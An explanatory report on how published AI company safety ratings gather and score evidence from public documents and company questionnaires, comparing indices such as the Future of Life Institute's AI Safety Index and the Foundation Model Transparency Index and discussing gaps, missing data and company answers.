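# Public documents and company questionnaires as evidence for rating AI companies' safety

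## What AI company safety ratings measure and what evidence they use

AI company safety ratings are published comparisons of the companies that build advanced AI models. Raters draw up a list of questions, called indicators, look for evidence on each one for each company, and turn what they find into scores or grades. Non-profit organisations and university researchers make most of these ratings for regulators, investors, business customers and campaigners, who cannot see the companies from the inside.

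Much of the evidence comes from the companies being rated. Each company writes its own documents, chooses which to publish, and chooses whether to answer raters' questions. The evidence therefore often has gaps, and how raters treat them can determine a company's ranking.

### From evidence to score

The *AI Safety Index* (2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, grades companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Three of the four indicators in the governance and accountability domain concern whistleblowing: whether outsiders can read the company's policy, how good the policy is, and how the company has treated employees who spoke up. Policy quality is a good indicator to follow through the whole rating process.

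The choice of indicators depends on what evidence raters can expect to find. The institute does not assess what companies spend on protecting model weights (the files that make up a trained model, which a thief could copy), because companies rarely disclose it. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) had less choice in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, because they took their 30 indicators from the text of promises that 16 companies had made to the US government. Those promises included weight security, on which 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

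Raters choose companies in different ways. For its July 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute selected nine, based on a public leaderboard of model performance and continued investment in new models, and required at least one each from North America, Europe and Asia. SaferAI, a non-profit that works on AI risk management, rates safety frameworks, which are companies' published policies on how they will identify, measure and limit severe risks from their models. Its study, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), scored only the twelve companies that had promised a framework at the 2024 AI Seoul Summit and then published one. The French company Mistral had made the promise but published no framework, so SaferAI's ranking leaves it out. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers included Mistral and gave it an F for safety frameworks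 because it had not published one.

Then the raters collect evidence. For whistleblowing policies, the institute's staff looked for material anyone could open without a login, such as policy documents, codes of conduct and reporting portals, and added what companies had told them in a survey. They found no public whistleblowing policy from Google DeepMind. But Google describes ways to raise a concern and promises no retaliation in its code of conduct, and the company gave more detail in its survey answers. All of this went into a "grading sheet".

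In the first of two scoring stages, staff at the institute rated each policy from 0 to 10 on 29 sub-indicators, entering 0 where they had no information. They derived most of the sub-indicators from international standards for whistleblowing systems and the EU's whistleblowing directive. Google DeepMind averaged 5.6 overall. It got 10 for the range of people its policy protects, 2 for how easily those people can find the policy, and 0 for anonymous two-way contact between the person reporting and the investigators.

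A panel of seven outside experts received the grading sheets, and those who covered the governance domain gave each company one letter grade for the whole domain. No formula linked that grade to the 5.6, so a reviewer could give more weight to how a company had treated its critics than to the wording of its policy.

In the last step, the institute converts the letter grades to numbers (an A is 4.0, an F is 0), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the six domains. Each domain counts equally, regardless of how many indicators it has. If reviewers weigh all indicators in a domain equally, policy quality makes up one twenty-fourth of a company's overall score, the three whistleblowing indicators together make up one eighth, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators makes up one sixtieth.

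The other large recurring rating uses simpler scoring. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators worth one point each, so its one indicator on whistleblowing makes up 1% of the total score.

### Who produces the evidence

Raters use five kinds of evidence, which differ in who produces them, who can check them and who decides whether they exist.

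*Public documents* are anything a company has published about itself, such as policies, research papers, blog posts, safety frameworks, and system cards, which come out with a model and describe its abilities, risks, tests and safeguards. Anyone can check what such a document says, but it is harder to check whether it is true, and the Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it has to assume official reports are truthful. Companies also do not always follow their own documents. Stelling and colleagues point to xAI, which committed in its framework to share evaluation results and then released its Grok 4 model without a model card. Companies mostly decide for themselves whether to publish a document, though California now requires large developers to publish a safety framework.

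*Questionnaire answers* also come from the company, but the rater chooses the questions. The Future of Life Institute sent out 35 questions in April 2026, and five of the nine companies it rates replied. The Foundation Model Transparency Index uses its full list of 100 indicators as the questionnaire. Seven companies wrote their own reports on all 100 (company-prepared reports), and the researchers compiled reports on the other six from public sources (team-prepared reports). Both groups publish the answers, so a former employee or a journalist can at least dispute a claim they know is wrong. Company documents and questionnaire answers are both self-reports, meaning statements by a company about its own practices.

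*Press and insider reports* come from journalists, employees and people in lawsuits. A company cannot fully control whether these reports exist, but it can make speaking out expensive. After Meta invoked a non-disparagement agreement, an arbitration ruling left its former director Sarah Wynn-Williams facing $50,000 for each breach. The reports can also be wrong or unproven. The institute's grading sheet includes a Google employee's claim of retaliation for whistleblowing and its later dismissal by a British employment judge. Coverage is also uneven across companies. The institute found no record of whistleblowing incidents at DeepSeek, Z.ai or Mistral, which may mean that their staff had nothing to report or that fewer reporters were watching. Wang and colleagues exclude this kind of evidence because they think it is fairer to judge companies only on what they chose to publish, since each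 company then controls its own score.

*Outside tests* examine the product. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested the safeguards of four leading models under identical conditions. It measured how much an attacker would have to spend to make each model reliably help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks (*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, 2026). The tester decides whether to run such a test, and anyone with the same access can try to repeat it. Companies keep some influence through their terms of use, because researchers may fear legal action if they probe a model without permission. A larger limit is that testing a chatbot can't show how its maker treats its staff, including whether it protects employees who report dangers.

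An *audit* could reveal that, since an auditor is an outside party with access to non-public evidence. But unless a law or contract requires that access, the company again decides whether to grant it. The ratings described here do not include audits by the raters themselves.

### What a missing answer means

Much of the dispute over these ratings comes from the difference between transparency and practice. A transparency rating measures what the public can know about a company, so zero is the correct score for a fact the company has not disclosed. A safety rating is meant to measure what the company does, so an undisclosed fact is missing data and scoring it zero is a guess.

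Mistral's whistleblowing policy shows the difference between rating disclosure and rating quality. Mistral states that it has "a formalized whistleblower policy", but the Future of Life Institute found no public copy. The matching indicator in the Foundation Model Transparency Index measures whether a developer discloses a whistleblower protection policy, so a developer with an unpublished policy fails it however good the policy is. The institute's own indicator measures how well the policy protects people, and 27 of Mistral's 29 entries on it are 0. A 0 could mean that the policy lacks a protection, such as a ban on demoting employees who report a danger, or only that outsiders can't see it.

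The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice, but its recommendations do not always distinguish the two. It advises Alibaba Cloud to "Establish and publicize a whistleblower policy", although its grading sheet notes that Alibaba's code of ethics refers to existing whistleblower rules. The evidence supports the advice to publicize a policy, but supports the advice to establish one only if the existing rules do not amount to a policy, which an outsider cannot know.

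Transparency ratings have the opposite weakness, because a high score doesn't prove good conduct. A company that trains its models on rented computers may not know how much energy the training used. Wan and colleagues still award the point for energy use if the company discloses that it lacks the figure and names the supplier that has it. This is sensible in a measure of openness, but readers don't learn how much energy was used.

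The two types have to be distinguished indicator by indicator, because whole ratings don't fit neatly into either. The AI Safety Index is a safety rating, but one of its whistleblowing indicators and several in its information-sharing domain measure only what outsiders can read. On those indicators, a company that publishes nothing should score zero. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, meanwhile, includes an indicator for something a company does, which is running a public bug bounty that pays outsiders for finding flaws.

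Some raters defend giving a zero for missing public evidence even when the criterion concerns conduct. Stelling and colleagues say they built their criteria around practices that companies ought to document publicly, so a gap in the document is itself a failing. Wang and colleagues admit that only one of the eight White House commitments involved publishing anything, and that companies may have kept the others without leaving public evidence. They still consider public evidence a fair standard because the companies made their promises publicly and have spoken in favour of transparency. These are decent arguments for marking a company down for not disclosing, but they don't show what the company does in private. Companies also sometimes have a good reason not to disclose. Wang and colleagues note that a full account of how a company guards its model weights could help someone steal them.

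### The main ratings

A fifth rating, Zach Stein-Perlman's AI Lab Watch, evaluates what leading developers do to avert catastrophic risks. A sixth, by the non-profit Partnership on AI, tracks how openly developers document the effects of their models once people are using them. Its *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) rates progress on four practices, such as sharing usage information and reporting incidents, as "limited", "moderate" or "significant". It rates the leading organisations and the rest of the field as two groups and does not score individual companies. According to Smith (2026), in *Report on foundation model impacts released*, the assessment broke the four practices down into 19 smaller processes.

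| Rating | Publisher | Latest edition | Companies | Evidence rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Index | Future of Life Institute | July 2026 (fourth) | 9 | Public documents, press reports, outside tests and a voluntary questionnaire |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index | Wan and colleagues, at Stanford and other universities | December 2025 (third) | 13 | Company-prepared reports where companies submit them; otherwise team-prepared reports from public sources |
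| Ratings of safety frameworks | SaferAI | July 2026 | 12 in the study by Stelling and colleagues | In that study, the text of the safety framework and nothing else |
| AI Lab Watch | Zach Stein-Perlman | September 2025 | Leading developers, among them Google DeepMind and Meta | Broader than frameworks; takes in model cards and safety research |
| White House commitments study | Wang and colleagues | 2025 (single study, evidence to December 2024) | 16 | Only what the company itself published; no leaks, press or outside analysis |
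| Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts | Partnership on AI | April 2026 | 13 organisations | More than 150 public papers, articles, websites and reports |

The evidence a rating uses, shown in the last column, can change which company ranks higher. SaferAI's study gives Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20, a difference that means very little, while AI Lab Watch gives Google DeepMind 20, four times Meta's 5. The AI Safety Index also ranks Google DeepMind higher. Stelling and colleagues attribute the disagreement to their decision to read only the frameworks. Meta's framework has firmer commitments on modelling threats and on monitoring models after release, whereas Google DeepMind's relies on phrases like "may be updated if deemed necessary". The other two ratings also credit published safety research and model cards. The raters use different criteria too, so the difference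 in evidence may not explain the whole gap.

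## Rating companies from their public documents

Some raters score companies using only the published documents they can find, without questioning the companies. A company can't stop such a rating by ignoring it, but the raters depend on their own searches and on what companies have chosen to publish.

### The procedure

Wang and colleagues, who scored 16 companies on their promises to the White House, describe each step of their procedure. They first gathered each company's main documents on generative AI, including blog posts, research papers, bug bounty pages and usage policies. Then, for each of the 480 pairs of company and indicator, they used a script to ask Perplexity, an AI search engine, what the company had done since the start of 2023 that might fit the indicator. They checked the documents behind the links it returned. Using the same wording for every pair helps because researchers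 might otherwise search more thoroughly for companies they know well.

Raters also need a rule for which sources count. Wang and colleagues accepted only what a company had deliberately released. Most of the promises didn't require publication, but the companies had made them in public. Stelling and colleagues, who evaluated safety frameworks for SaferAI, were stricter and read only the frameworks. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, had also used system cards and research papers. The team dropped these partly because a framework is a standing commitment, whereas a paper may describe something the company did once. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (having testers look for dangers nobody has listed) in 2022, and readers of that work can't tell whether the company still does it. The team also worried that large companies would gain an advantage simply by publishing more.

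A cut-off date keeps the companies that are scored last from having more time to publish. Wang and colleagues ignored everything that appeared after 31 December 2024. But a shared cut-off doesn't give companies equal time if they made their promises on different dates. The first seven companies signed the White House promises in July 2023 and had seventeen months to publish evidence. Apple, which came last in the ratings, signed in July 2024 and had five months.

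Ratings also go out of date when companies change their documents after the cut-off. Stelling and colleagues ranked Anthropic first based on its May 2025 framework. Anthropic issued a new version in February 2026. The Future of Life Institute criticises the new version for replacing a commitment to pause development unilaterally with a commitment to consider a pause, depending on what competitors do.

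Two members of Wang's team independently scored all 480 pairs, giving each a 1 or 0 and noting a source and a quotation for every score. They agreed on 363 pairs, or 75.6 per cent. Companies earned about half of all the points, and at that rate two people guessing at random would agree about half the time, so the scorers' agreement was roughly halfway between chance and perfect. Wan and colleagues report 89.4 per cent agreement over 1,300 pairs on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which by the same calculation is about three quarters of the way from chance to perfect.

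The wording of the indicators probably explains much of the difference. Wan's team wrote its own indicators, so it could make them precise. Wang's team took its indicators from a three-page government document that includes broad commitments, such as one in which companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams".

The whole team then discussed and settled each of the 117 disagreements, writing more specific criteria as they went. For instance, a company passed on "empowering" its trust and safety team if it named such a team and its documents showed that the team had adequate resources or the authority to deal with risks. Only Google and Inflection passed. Writing criteria during the scoring is practical, but it means the researchers had already seen some of the evidence when they set the criteria.

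In Stelling and colleagues' evaluation, one researcher scored three of the four parts, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores. Reviewers who start from someone else's score may be inclined to keep it, and because no two researchers scored the same part independently, nobody can calculate how often they would have disagreed.

The last step is to let companies correct errors. Wang and colleagues describe no such step. Wan and colleagues sent all 13 companies their draft scores, including those that had not taken part, and gave them a week for a first response. On average, companies clarified, corrected or updated the evidence on 18.9 of the 100 indicators, and their scores rose by 9.7 points. Some of that rise came from companies disclosing new information, so it doesn't measure the raters' mistakes. The step is also biased, because companies have little reason to report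 errors in their favour.

### Two studies that used only documents

In the White House study, the companies earned 53 per cent of the available points on average. OpenAI led with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic (80), Google (77) and Microsoft (73), while Apple got 13. All 16 companies had published something about what their models can do, which also helps to sell them. None had published enough to show that it was keeping another promise, to help citizens understand the technology.

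The six highest scorers were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety. They averaged 74 per cent, against 41 for the other ten. All six were also among the first seven companies to sign, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices fit the promises better. Documents alone can't distinguish this from another possible explanation, that these companies have more people to write things down. Wan and colleagues, who scored five of the six in their own index, note that forum members often use their greater resources to develop written policies.

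Some of the points mean little because companies received them for promises that did not apply to them. The highest average for any promise, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated sound and images so that people can recognise them. Half of the companies made no models that produce either, and all of these received the full four points out of the study's total of 30. Apple, which does make such models, earned the same number in the whole study.

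Stelling and colleagues compared AI companies' written risk policies with established practice in older dangerous industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. They adapted principles from those industries into 65 weighted criteria, in four parts that count equally. Each criterion has a checklist. For risk tolerance, a policy should state the most harm the company is willing to accept, for example as a sum of economic damage from cyberattacks or a number of deaths from chemical weapons. The scorers then rated the policy on each criterion at one of seven levels between 0 and 100 per cent, and gave "we may consider" a lower score than "we will".

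Anthropic came first with 34 per cent, just ahead of OpenAI with 33, and Cohere came last with 8. The median was 18.

| Part of the evaluation | Median | Best company | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying risks | 16% | OpenAI, 32% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | OpenAI, 28% | 39% |
| Treating risks | 21% | Anthropic, 41% | 54% |
| Governing risks | 20% | Anthropic, 49% | 75% |

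The peer ceiling is the score of an imaginary company that matched the best of the twelve frameworks on every criterion. Overall it is 54 per cent, three times the median, so most companies could do much better by copying their rivals. The gap is widest in governance. For example, seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, although auditing is an old and well-understood practice. Copying would help less on some other criteria, such as having a way to discover kinds of risk that nobody has listed yet, where no company scored above 10 per cent.

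The ceiling is also well short of 100, so the low scores partly reflect an ambitious benchmark. Stelling and colleagues call it aspirational and point out that the older industries had decades to develop their practices. A score of 18 per cent therefore doesn't mean that a company does 18 per cent of what is feasible today.

The Emirati company G42 came third with 24 per cent, but this result needs extra caution because SaferAI had helped to write the company's framework. Stelling and colleagues disclose this in a footnote, and readers can check G42's scores against the quotations they are based on.

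### What the method does well

The main strength of document-only ratings is that anyone who disagrees with a score can open the same document and score it again. Wang and colleagues published a justification and references for each of their 480 scores, along with their search scripts and the sources they compiled. Stelling and colleagues published more than 100,000 words of reasoning and suggestions on their 780 scores.

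Publishing detailed scores lets outsiders find errors in a rating. Wang and colleagues write that 11 companies, including Palantir, scored zero on protecting model weights. But in their detailed table, Palantir has full marks on all three weight-security indicators, which leaves ten zeros. Its total is also 47 per cent in the table and 37 per cent in the text. A reader can see these discrepancies but would have to check Palantir's documents to tell which version is right. The Future of Life Institute also publishes its evidence, but it keeps its reviewers' individual grades confidential, so an outsider could not find a similar error in them.

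The other strength of public documents is that raters can apply the same rule to every company. They don't have to decide how far to trust one company's private assurance when another has given none, and a company doesn't lose points for being too busy to fill in a questionnaire. When Wan and colleagues asked 23 developers to report on themselves, only seven agreed, but the team could still rate xAI, Anthropic and four others by searching for public information.

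### What searchers miss

For those six companies, Wan and colleagues searched for public information on all 100 indicators themselves and also had an AI agent, built on Anthropic's Claude 4, do so under the same rules about sources. They then compared the results.

The agent missed information that people had found on an average of 8 indicators per company (range 4 to 16), while people missed information that the agent had found on an average of 13 (range 8 to 17). The agent missed information on fewer indicators than people did for five of the companies, and the two tied on Alibaba, at 16 each.

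People did better than the agent at finding information on how companies build their models, including the training data and computing power. The agent missed up to 8 indicators per company in this area and added at most one. Wan and colleagues think this is because the information is in a few documents, such as model cards, that someone has to read closely. The agent did better on what happens after release, such as usage policies and the handling of incidents, where it added information on 3 to 14 indicators per company. Facts on these topics are often scattered over many pages. People and the agent did about equally well on the models themselves.

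The agent also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, and experts had to remove it. Claude 4 dates from 2025, and current models are much more capable, so the agent's error rate is probably out of date. The human result is more worrying for ratings based only on documents, because specialists who spent weeks on the job overlooked something on about one indicator in eight. Some of what they missed would not have changed a score, since an extra detail may not be enough to earn the point, but the figure also excludes anything that both searches missed.

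A zero can therefore mean that the searchers missed evidence that exists. Wang and colleagues define a 0 as a search that did not find sufficient evidence, and they complain that companies often remove documents from their websites or bury them several layers deep. Wan's team found that missed information was the main problem with its own reports and that false finds were a much smaller one. If that holds generally, scores based only on documents tend to be too low, probably most of all for companies with untidy websites.

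### What silence can mean

Even a perfect search of public documents can't distinguish poor transparency from poor practice, and reviewers for the Future of Life Institute treated missing information differently. When they assessed governance at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, which all got an F, some reviewers found little to evaluate, while others noted that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers.

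The security of model weights is a good test case because two studies examined it a year apart. Wang and colleagues looked for published evidence of secure storage of the weights, a programme for detecting insider threats, and limits on which employees can access the weights. By their count, 11 of the 16 companies had published nothing that qualified by the end of 2024, though their table gives ten. These companies may have guarded their weights badly, or guarded them well without saying so publicly. Some of the 16 hardly develop models, so they had few weights to guard.

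In the 2025 transparency index, by contrast, Wan and colleagues found that 8 of 13 companies disclosed how they prevent theft or unauthorised release of their weights. This difference doesn't show that companies made rapid progress in a year, because only six companies appear in both studies, and just two of those, Meta and IBM, had scored zero in the first. Wan's team also used one broad indicator, whereas Wang's used three narrow ones.

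The biggest difference is that Wan's team had asked companies for the information. The team attributes the better result to new disclosures that some companies made because of the index. Companies had four to six weeks to prepare their reports, which is very little time to build a security programme, so at least some of them probably already had real measures that they hadn't disclosed. The worry that any disclosure would help thieves also looks exaggerated, at least at this level of detail. Anthropic and Google cite security as a reason for withholding other information, yet both disclosed enough here to earn the point.

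This shows that a zero on security is weak evidence of bad security, though it doesn't show that the companies that are still silent have good security. It also shows that asking a company a simple question can sometimes settle a matter that a long search of its public documents left open.

### Promises and conduct

Even when a company has published a lot, its documents mostly record what it has promised or decided. It may have designed its policies badly or may not follow them.

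Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with the child-protection organisations Thorn and the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children. They also note that end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents detection of child sexual exploitation. Their rule was to credit any constructive step, even if the company contradicted it elsewhere. This rule treats companies consistently, but a parent who saw the score would learn very little about how safe children are on Meta's products.

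Raters who rely on public documents can at least catch claims that a company's own documents don't support. Salesforce, for example, counted its bug bounty programme towards its White House promises. Wang and colleagues withheld the point because the company had not specified that the programme covers its AI systems.

Public documents are less useful for rating the quality of a company's safety processes. Stelling and colleagues scored whether a framework contains a process, not how good the process is. They admit that a company could earn points for a danger threshold so high that it would miss dangerous models, or for hiring an auditor who lacks expertise or independence.

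Companies can also rewrite the documents they are rated on. xAI's draft framework contained specific thresholds for dangerous capabilities. In July 2025 the company released Grok 4, whose hacking abilities exceeded the draft thresholds, and in August it published a final framework without them. A rater who scored only the final text could mark xAI down for vagueness but would not learn that the company had dropped limits its own model had already exceeded. To see this, a rater has to compare the final text with the draft, and Stelling and colleagues cite AI Lab Watch for that comparison.

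The reviewers for the Future of Life Institute, who also saw press reports, found that the whistleblowing records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Alibaba did not match the companies' policies. Ratings based only on a company's documents can therefore be too high, but they will be too low for a company whose staff take more care than its documents show.

### Differences between countries and business models

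These errors would matter less if they affected every company equally, but companies' publishing habits differ by country and line of business.

American AI companies often publish voluntary commitments. Chinese companies publish fewer, and the Future of Life Institute suggests that this is partly because they look to the state for guidance, including draft rules and standards that aren't formally binding. The institute therefore also gave its reviewers a guide to Chinese regulation. The guide explains that binding national rules require companies to register algorithms, assess security before deployment and label AI-generated content. Penalties include fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 per cent of turnover, and loss of a licence. A standard on the security of generative AI is formally voluntary but close to compulsory in practice, because regulators refer to it when judging whether companies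 have complied with the binding rules.

This correction is fair but limited. A security assessment that a company files with a regulator may protect users even if no outsider reads it. But also according to the guide, no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the severe risks of frontier models, so for those risks Chinese law doesn't make up for a company's lack of a safety framework.

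The extra material may also have made some reviewers too generous. The institute says the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect "the Chinese regulatory environment rather than independent safety leadership". This suggests that the companies got some credit for the laws that apply to them, and those laws are not evidence that the companies do more than the law requires.

Language also makes the comparison harder. Wan and colleagues had a Chinese speaker do an extra round of searches for Alibaba and DeepSeek, but they still warn that English-language searches may have missed information and that some of their indicators may reflect American ideas of accountability. Their experiment with the AI agent supports the first concern. Among the indicators covering what happens after release, the agent added the most for Alibaba (14) and Mistral (12), both based outside the United States.

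In the same index, the four companies that sell mainly to other businesses averaged 68 points, while the seven that serve both businesses and consumers averaged 30. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers take on some of a model's risks and so want to know more about it before they buy. But all four companies in the first group wrote their own reports, which tends to raise scores, so the gap overstates how much more such companies publish unprompted.

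Mistral, which came last in the July 2026 AI Safety Index, said in a statement quoted in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the index's approach penalises open-source efforts. Mistral releases open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. It argues that its customers decide how to adapt and deploy these models and can build in the safety controls they need. It also sees independent scrutiny of open models as a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone.

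The complaint is partly fair. One indicator in the index covers whether a company prevents people from removing a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it (training it further). A company that releases a model's weights has little control over that, and it can't monitor what people do with the model on their own computers. But releasing weights doesn't justify keeping a whistleblowing policy private or lacking the safety framework that Mistral promised in Seoul. Mistral's grade also reflects its models' poor results on safety benchmarks, although these tests don't include any controls that a customer might add.

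Open developers don't generally score lower than closed ones. In the transparency index, the five companies with open flagship models averaged 50 points and the eight with closed ones averaged 35. That lead comes entirely from IBM and AI21 Labs, since the other three, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, averaged only 30. Mistral was in the closed group because its flagship at the time, Medium 3, did not have open weights. It scored 18, down from 55 the year before, although in between the indicators had changed and Mistral had stopped writing its own report.

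*Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* (Nolan, 2026) covers a trillion-parameter open model that Mistral released in October 2026. The complaint fits Large 4 better than it fitted Medium 3. Outsiders can download Large 4 and test it themselves, but they still need documents from Mistral to learn how it decided the model was safe to release.

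## Rating companies from their answers to questionnaires

Raters who can't find a fact in a company's documents can ask the company for it. With a questionnaire, they can ask every company the same questions, including some about matters companies rarely write about in public, such as who pays the outside experts who test a model. But each company decides what to answer, and raters usually can't check whether the answers are true.

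The Future of Life Institute sends companies a mostly multiple-choice survey and passes the answers to its expert reviewers. The Foundation Model Transparency Index asks companies to write a report based on a scoring guide. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation that works on economic policy, publishes companies' answers to a common set of questions without grading them.

### The AI Safety Index survey

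The Future of Life Institute emailed its latest survey on 20 April 2026. Each company received a personal link that staff could share with colleagues. Companies could skip any question, and the institute asked them to leave out anything confidential because it would publish all responses in full after the grading.

The institute's methodology describes 35 questions, but its instructions to companies mention 34. The published survey has 35 questions and a box for further comments. Of the questions, 16 are about whistleblowing, seven about external testing before a model's release, three about the use of new models inside the company, and nine about safety practices, frameworks and teams. The previous edition had 34 questions, and the institute probably forgot to update the number after adding one about testers' ties to the companies, since the heading above the external testing questions still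 lists their number as six.

The survey focuses on subjects about which companies disclose little. In 2025 the Future of Life Institute used identical questions in both editions to track changes. But reused material can become outdated. The 2026 survey asked about each company's most capable public model but still listed 2025 models, such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. OpenAI and Google DeepMind ignored the list and answered for GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro.

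The institute defines its main terms so that companies don't each decide what counts as a whistleblowing policy. A company with different policies in different regions has to base its answers on the one that covers most of its managers, researchers and engineers working on frontier AI. This makes the answers easier to compare, but employees in other regions may have weaker protection that doesn't appear in the answers.

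Staff at the Future of Life Institute highlight companies' answers in the grading sheets so that reviewers can tell them apart from the public evidence. Reviewers also receive the full responses. Whether a company answers the questionnaire is itself an indicator, as it was in the July 2025 edition. The institute published each company's response for that edition as a separate file.

### What the companies answered

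The five companies that replied in 2026 differed a lot in how much they revealed.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind | Meta | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowing policy | Public | One public, one internal | "No changes since last year" | Not public, but summarised in its code of conduct | "No changes since last year" |
| Independent testing before release | Yes, with a long description | Yes, with links to system cards | Yes, naming three testers | Yes, naming eight testers | None |
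| Technical safety staff | Teams named, no number | Teams named, no number | No answer | Teams named, no number | "10+" |
| Safety framework | Implementation in progress | Substantially implemented | Fully implemented | Substantially implemented | None published |

Some answers contain facts that would be hard to establish from public documents. Z.ai, for example, said it had commissioned no independent tests before release.

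Google DeepMind disclosed that it had made very minor changes to Gemini 3.1 Pro between the final safety tests and the release, and that the summary in the model card didn't mention them. OpenAI said that outside testers finished their work after many of its own teams had started using the model. It also said it had no written policy requiring it to tell any outside body if a model exceeded the company's limit for unacceptable risk. The institute's recommendations to OpenAI cover both points.

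Admissions like these are among the most credible answers in the survey, because a company has little reason to invent facts that make it look worse. OpenAI made two more in the whistleblowing section. Asked whom its policy protects against retaliation, it ticked every group except former employees. Asked which concerns staff can report, it did not tick misleading statements to outsiders about what its AI can do. Anthropic and Meta ticked every option for both questions.

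Meta disclosed that it is developing a procedure for employees to report breaches of its safety framework, anonymously if they wish. The reports will ultimately go to an internal governance function, the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This detail is useful but also raises a concern, because an employee may want to report a decision that one of these executives made.

Other answers mostly lead back to public documents, so they save raters some searching but add little evidence. The institute asked companies which emergency response measures they had in place, such as a full drill within the past year. Anthropic replied with links to its safety framework and other material, which a reader has to search to find out whether it has held a drill. When asked about notifying the authorities, Google DeepMind quoted a paragraph of its framework in which it says only that it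 "aims" to share information in some circumstances.

Companies can also reply to a question without answering it. The institute asked companies what safety testing they require before deploying a model widely among their own staff. OpenAI chose "Other" and explained why internal use becomes riskier as models get better at hacking. It then described how it monitors its coding agents, which it had already explained publicly, but named no testing requirement.

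Google DeepMind and Z.ai skipped the remaining 15 whistleblowing questions by saying that nothing had changed. That is reasonable if true, but readers then have to look up the answers in an earlier edition. The institute also asked for an approximate number of technical safety staff, and only Z.ai gave one. Z.ai's team works on product safety, such as preventing users from getting around a model's safeguards, so readers can learn little from the number about longer-term research.

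### Who pays the testers

In earlier editions, the institute asked whether companies commissioned tests from independent organisations, which it defined as those without financial or governance ties to the company. Many testers charge for their work, which is a financial tie, so a company that took the definition literally might have left out serious tests that a company reading it loosely would have received credit for.

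In 2026 the institute added a question about each tester's financial and governance ties to the company, and any "material commercial dependency" on it. Reviewers could then give credit for a test and separately consider how independent the tester was.

OpenAI's answer is informative partly for what it omits. It listed the US and British government institutes and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, as having no financial ties to it and no material dependency. It listed Apollo Research, Irregular and SecureBio only among the organisations without governance ties. This suggests that those three do have a financial tie to OpenAI, though the company didn't say so directly. It didn't classify Gray Swan or FAR.AI, although it had named both as testers of GPT-5.5. It also said that it gives testers free use of its models as needed and doesn't regard this as a financial incentive.

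Google DeepMind said it pays testers for their time and that the payments don't depend on their conclusions. Such payments don't directly reward a favorable conclusion, but a tester that hopes for another contract may still hesitate to embarrass its client, so the question about dependency is useful. Google DeepMind said it checks for commercial dependency but didn't say what it had found for any of the three testers it named.

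The new question would have worked better if the institute had also rewritten the one before it, which still defines independent testers as having no financial or governance ties. Meta included Scale AI among the eight testers it listed in answer to that earlier question, although Wan and colleagues describe a "major acquisition of Scale AI by Meta". Meta and Anthropic both left the question about ties blank. A reader who saw only Meta's list would think the testers were more independent than they are.

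Companies also reported in the survey how much access testers had. OpenAI and Meta gave at least one tester a "helpful-only" model, one not trained to refuse harmful requests. Google DeepMind switched off the relevant safety filters but did not report providing a helpful-only model. A model that refuses a dangerous task may still be able to do it, so testers who see only the refusal could underestimate what an attacker might get out of the model.

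### Writing reports to a scoring guide

Companies know in advance what will earn a point in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. Each of the 100 indicators comes with a definition, notes on what would satisfy it, and an example of a satisfactory disclosure. Outside reviewers and an advisory board commented on the 2025 indicators before Wan's team approached companies in late April.

Companies that agreed to take part chose their flagship model in consultation with the team. They had four to six weeks for writing, and they needed that time to collect information from different departments and decide what they could release. This took much more work than filling in the AI Safety Index survey, where a company can answer most questions by ticking a box.

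Many companies contested their draft scores in long email exchanges and online meetings. AI21 Labs, an Israeli developer, gained 19 points at this stage, the most of any company. The team also sent companies the finished reports to check before publication.

A company rated by a transparency index can find out why it missed a point and then publish the missing information. This suits the index's purpose because the public gets the information. The same procedure would be riskier in a safety rating, where a company could learn which description of its practices earns credit and adopt that description without changing the practices.

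The index also shows how much the wording of a question matters. In earlier editions, a company could earn a point with a broad description of what its model could do. Wan and colleagues decided that readers learned nothing useful from phrases such as "text generation", so they now ask which abilities the company specifically optimised for in the later stages of training.

The team asked for less on some subjects. When it asked companies to list all their data sources, they disclosed nothing, so it now asks for the five largest and is lenient about how companies rank them. This compromise is sensible, though a controversial source in sixth place will stay hidden. The team also generally awards the point when a contract forbids a disclosure, provided the company is clear about the obligation. This is more generous than it sounds, because the company agreed to the contract.

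Such specific questions can cover matters that companies seldom address in a system card. The indicators include how a company divides its computing power among teams, how it organises the staff who build the model, and what it tells the people who produce training data and how much it pays them. In 2024, the first year in which companies wrote their own reports, several revealed for the first time how much computing power they had used to train their flagship models. Several others clarified that they used no human labour to create training data, which outsiders could not have concluded if the companies had said nothing.

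### The G7 questionnaire

The G7 governments began the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023 and agreed on a voluntary code of conduct with 11 recommended actions for developers of advanced AI. They later asked the OECD to create a way for organisations to report how they follow the code. The OECD launched the reporting questionnaire in February 2025, with 39 questions on seven themes, including risk evaluation, security and incident management.

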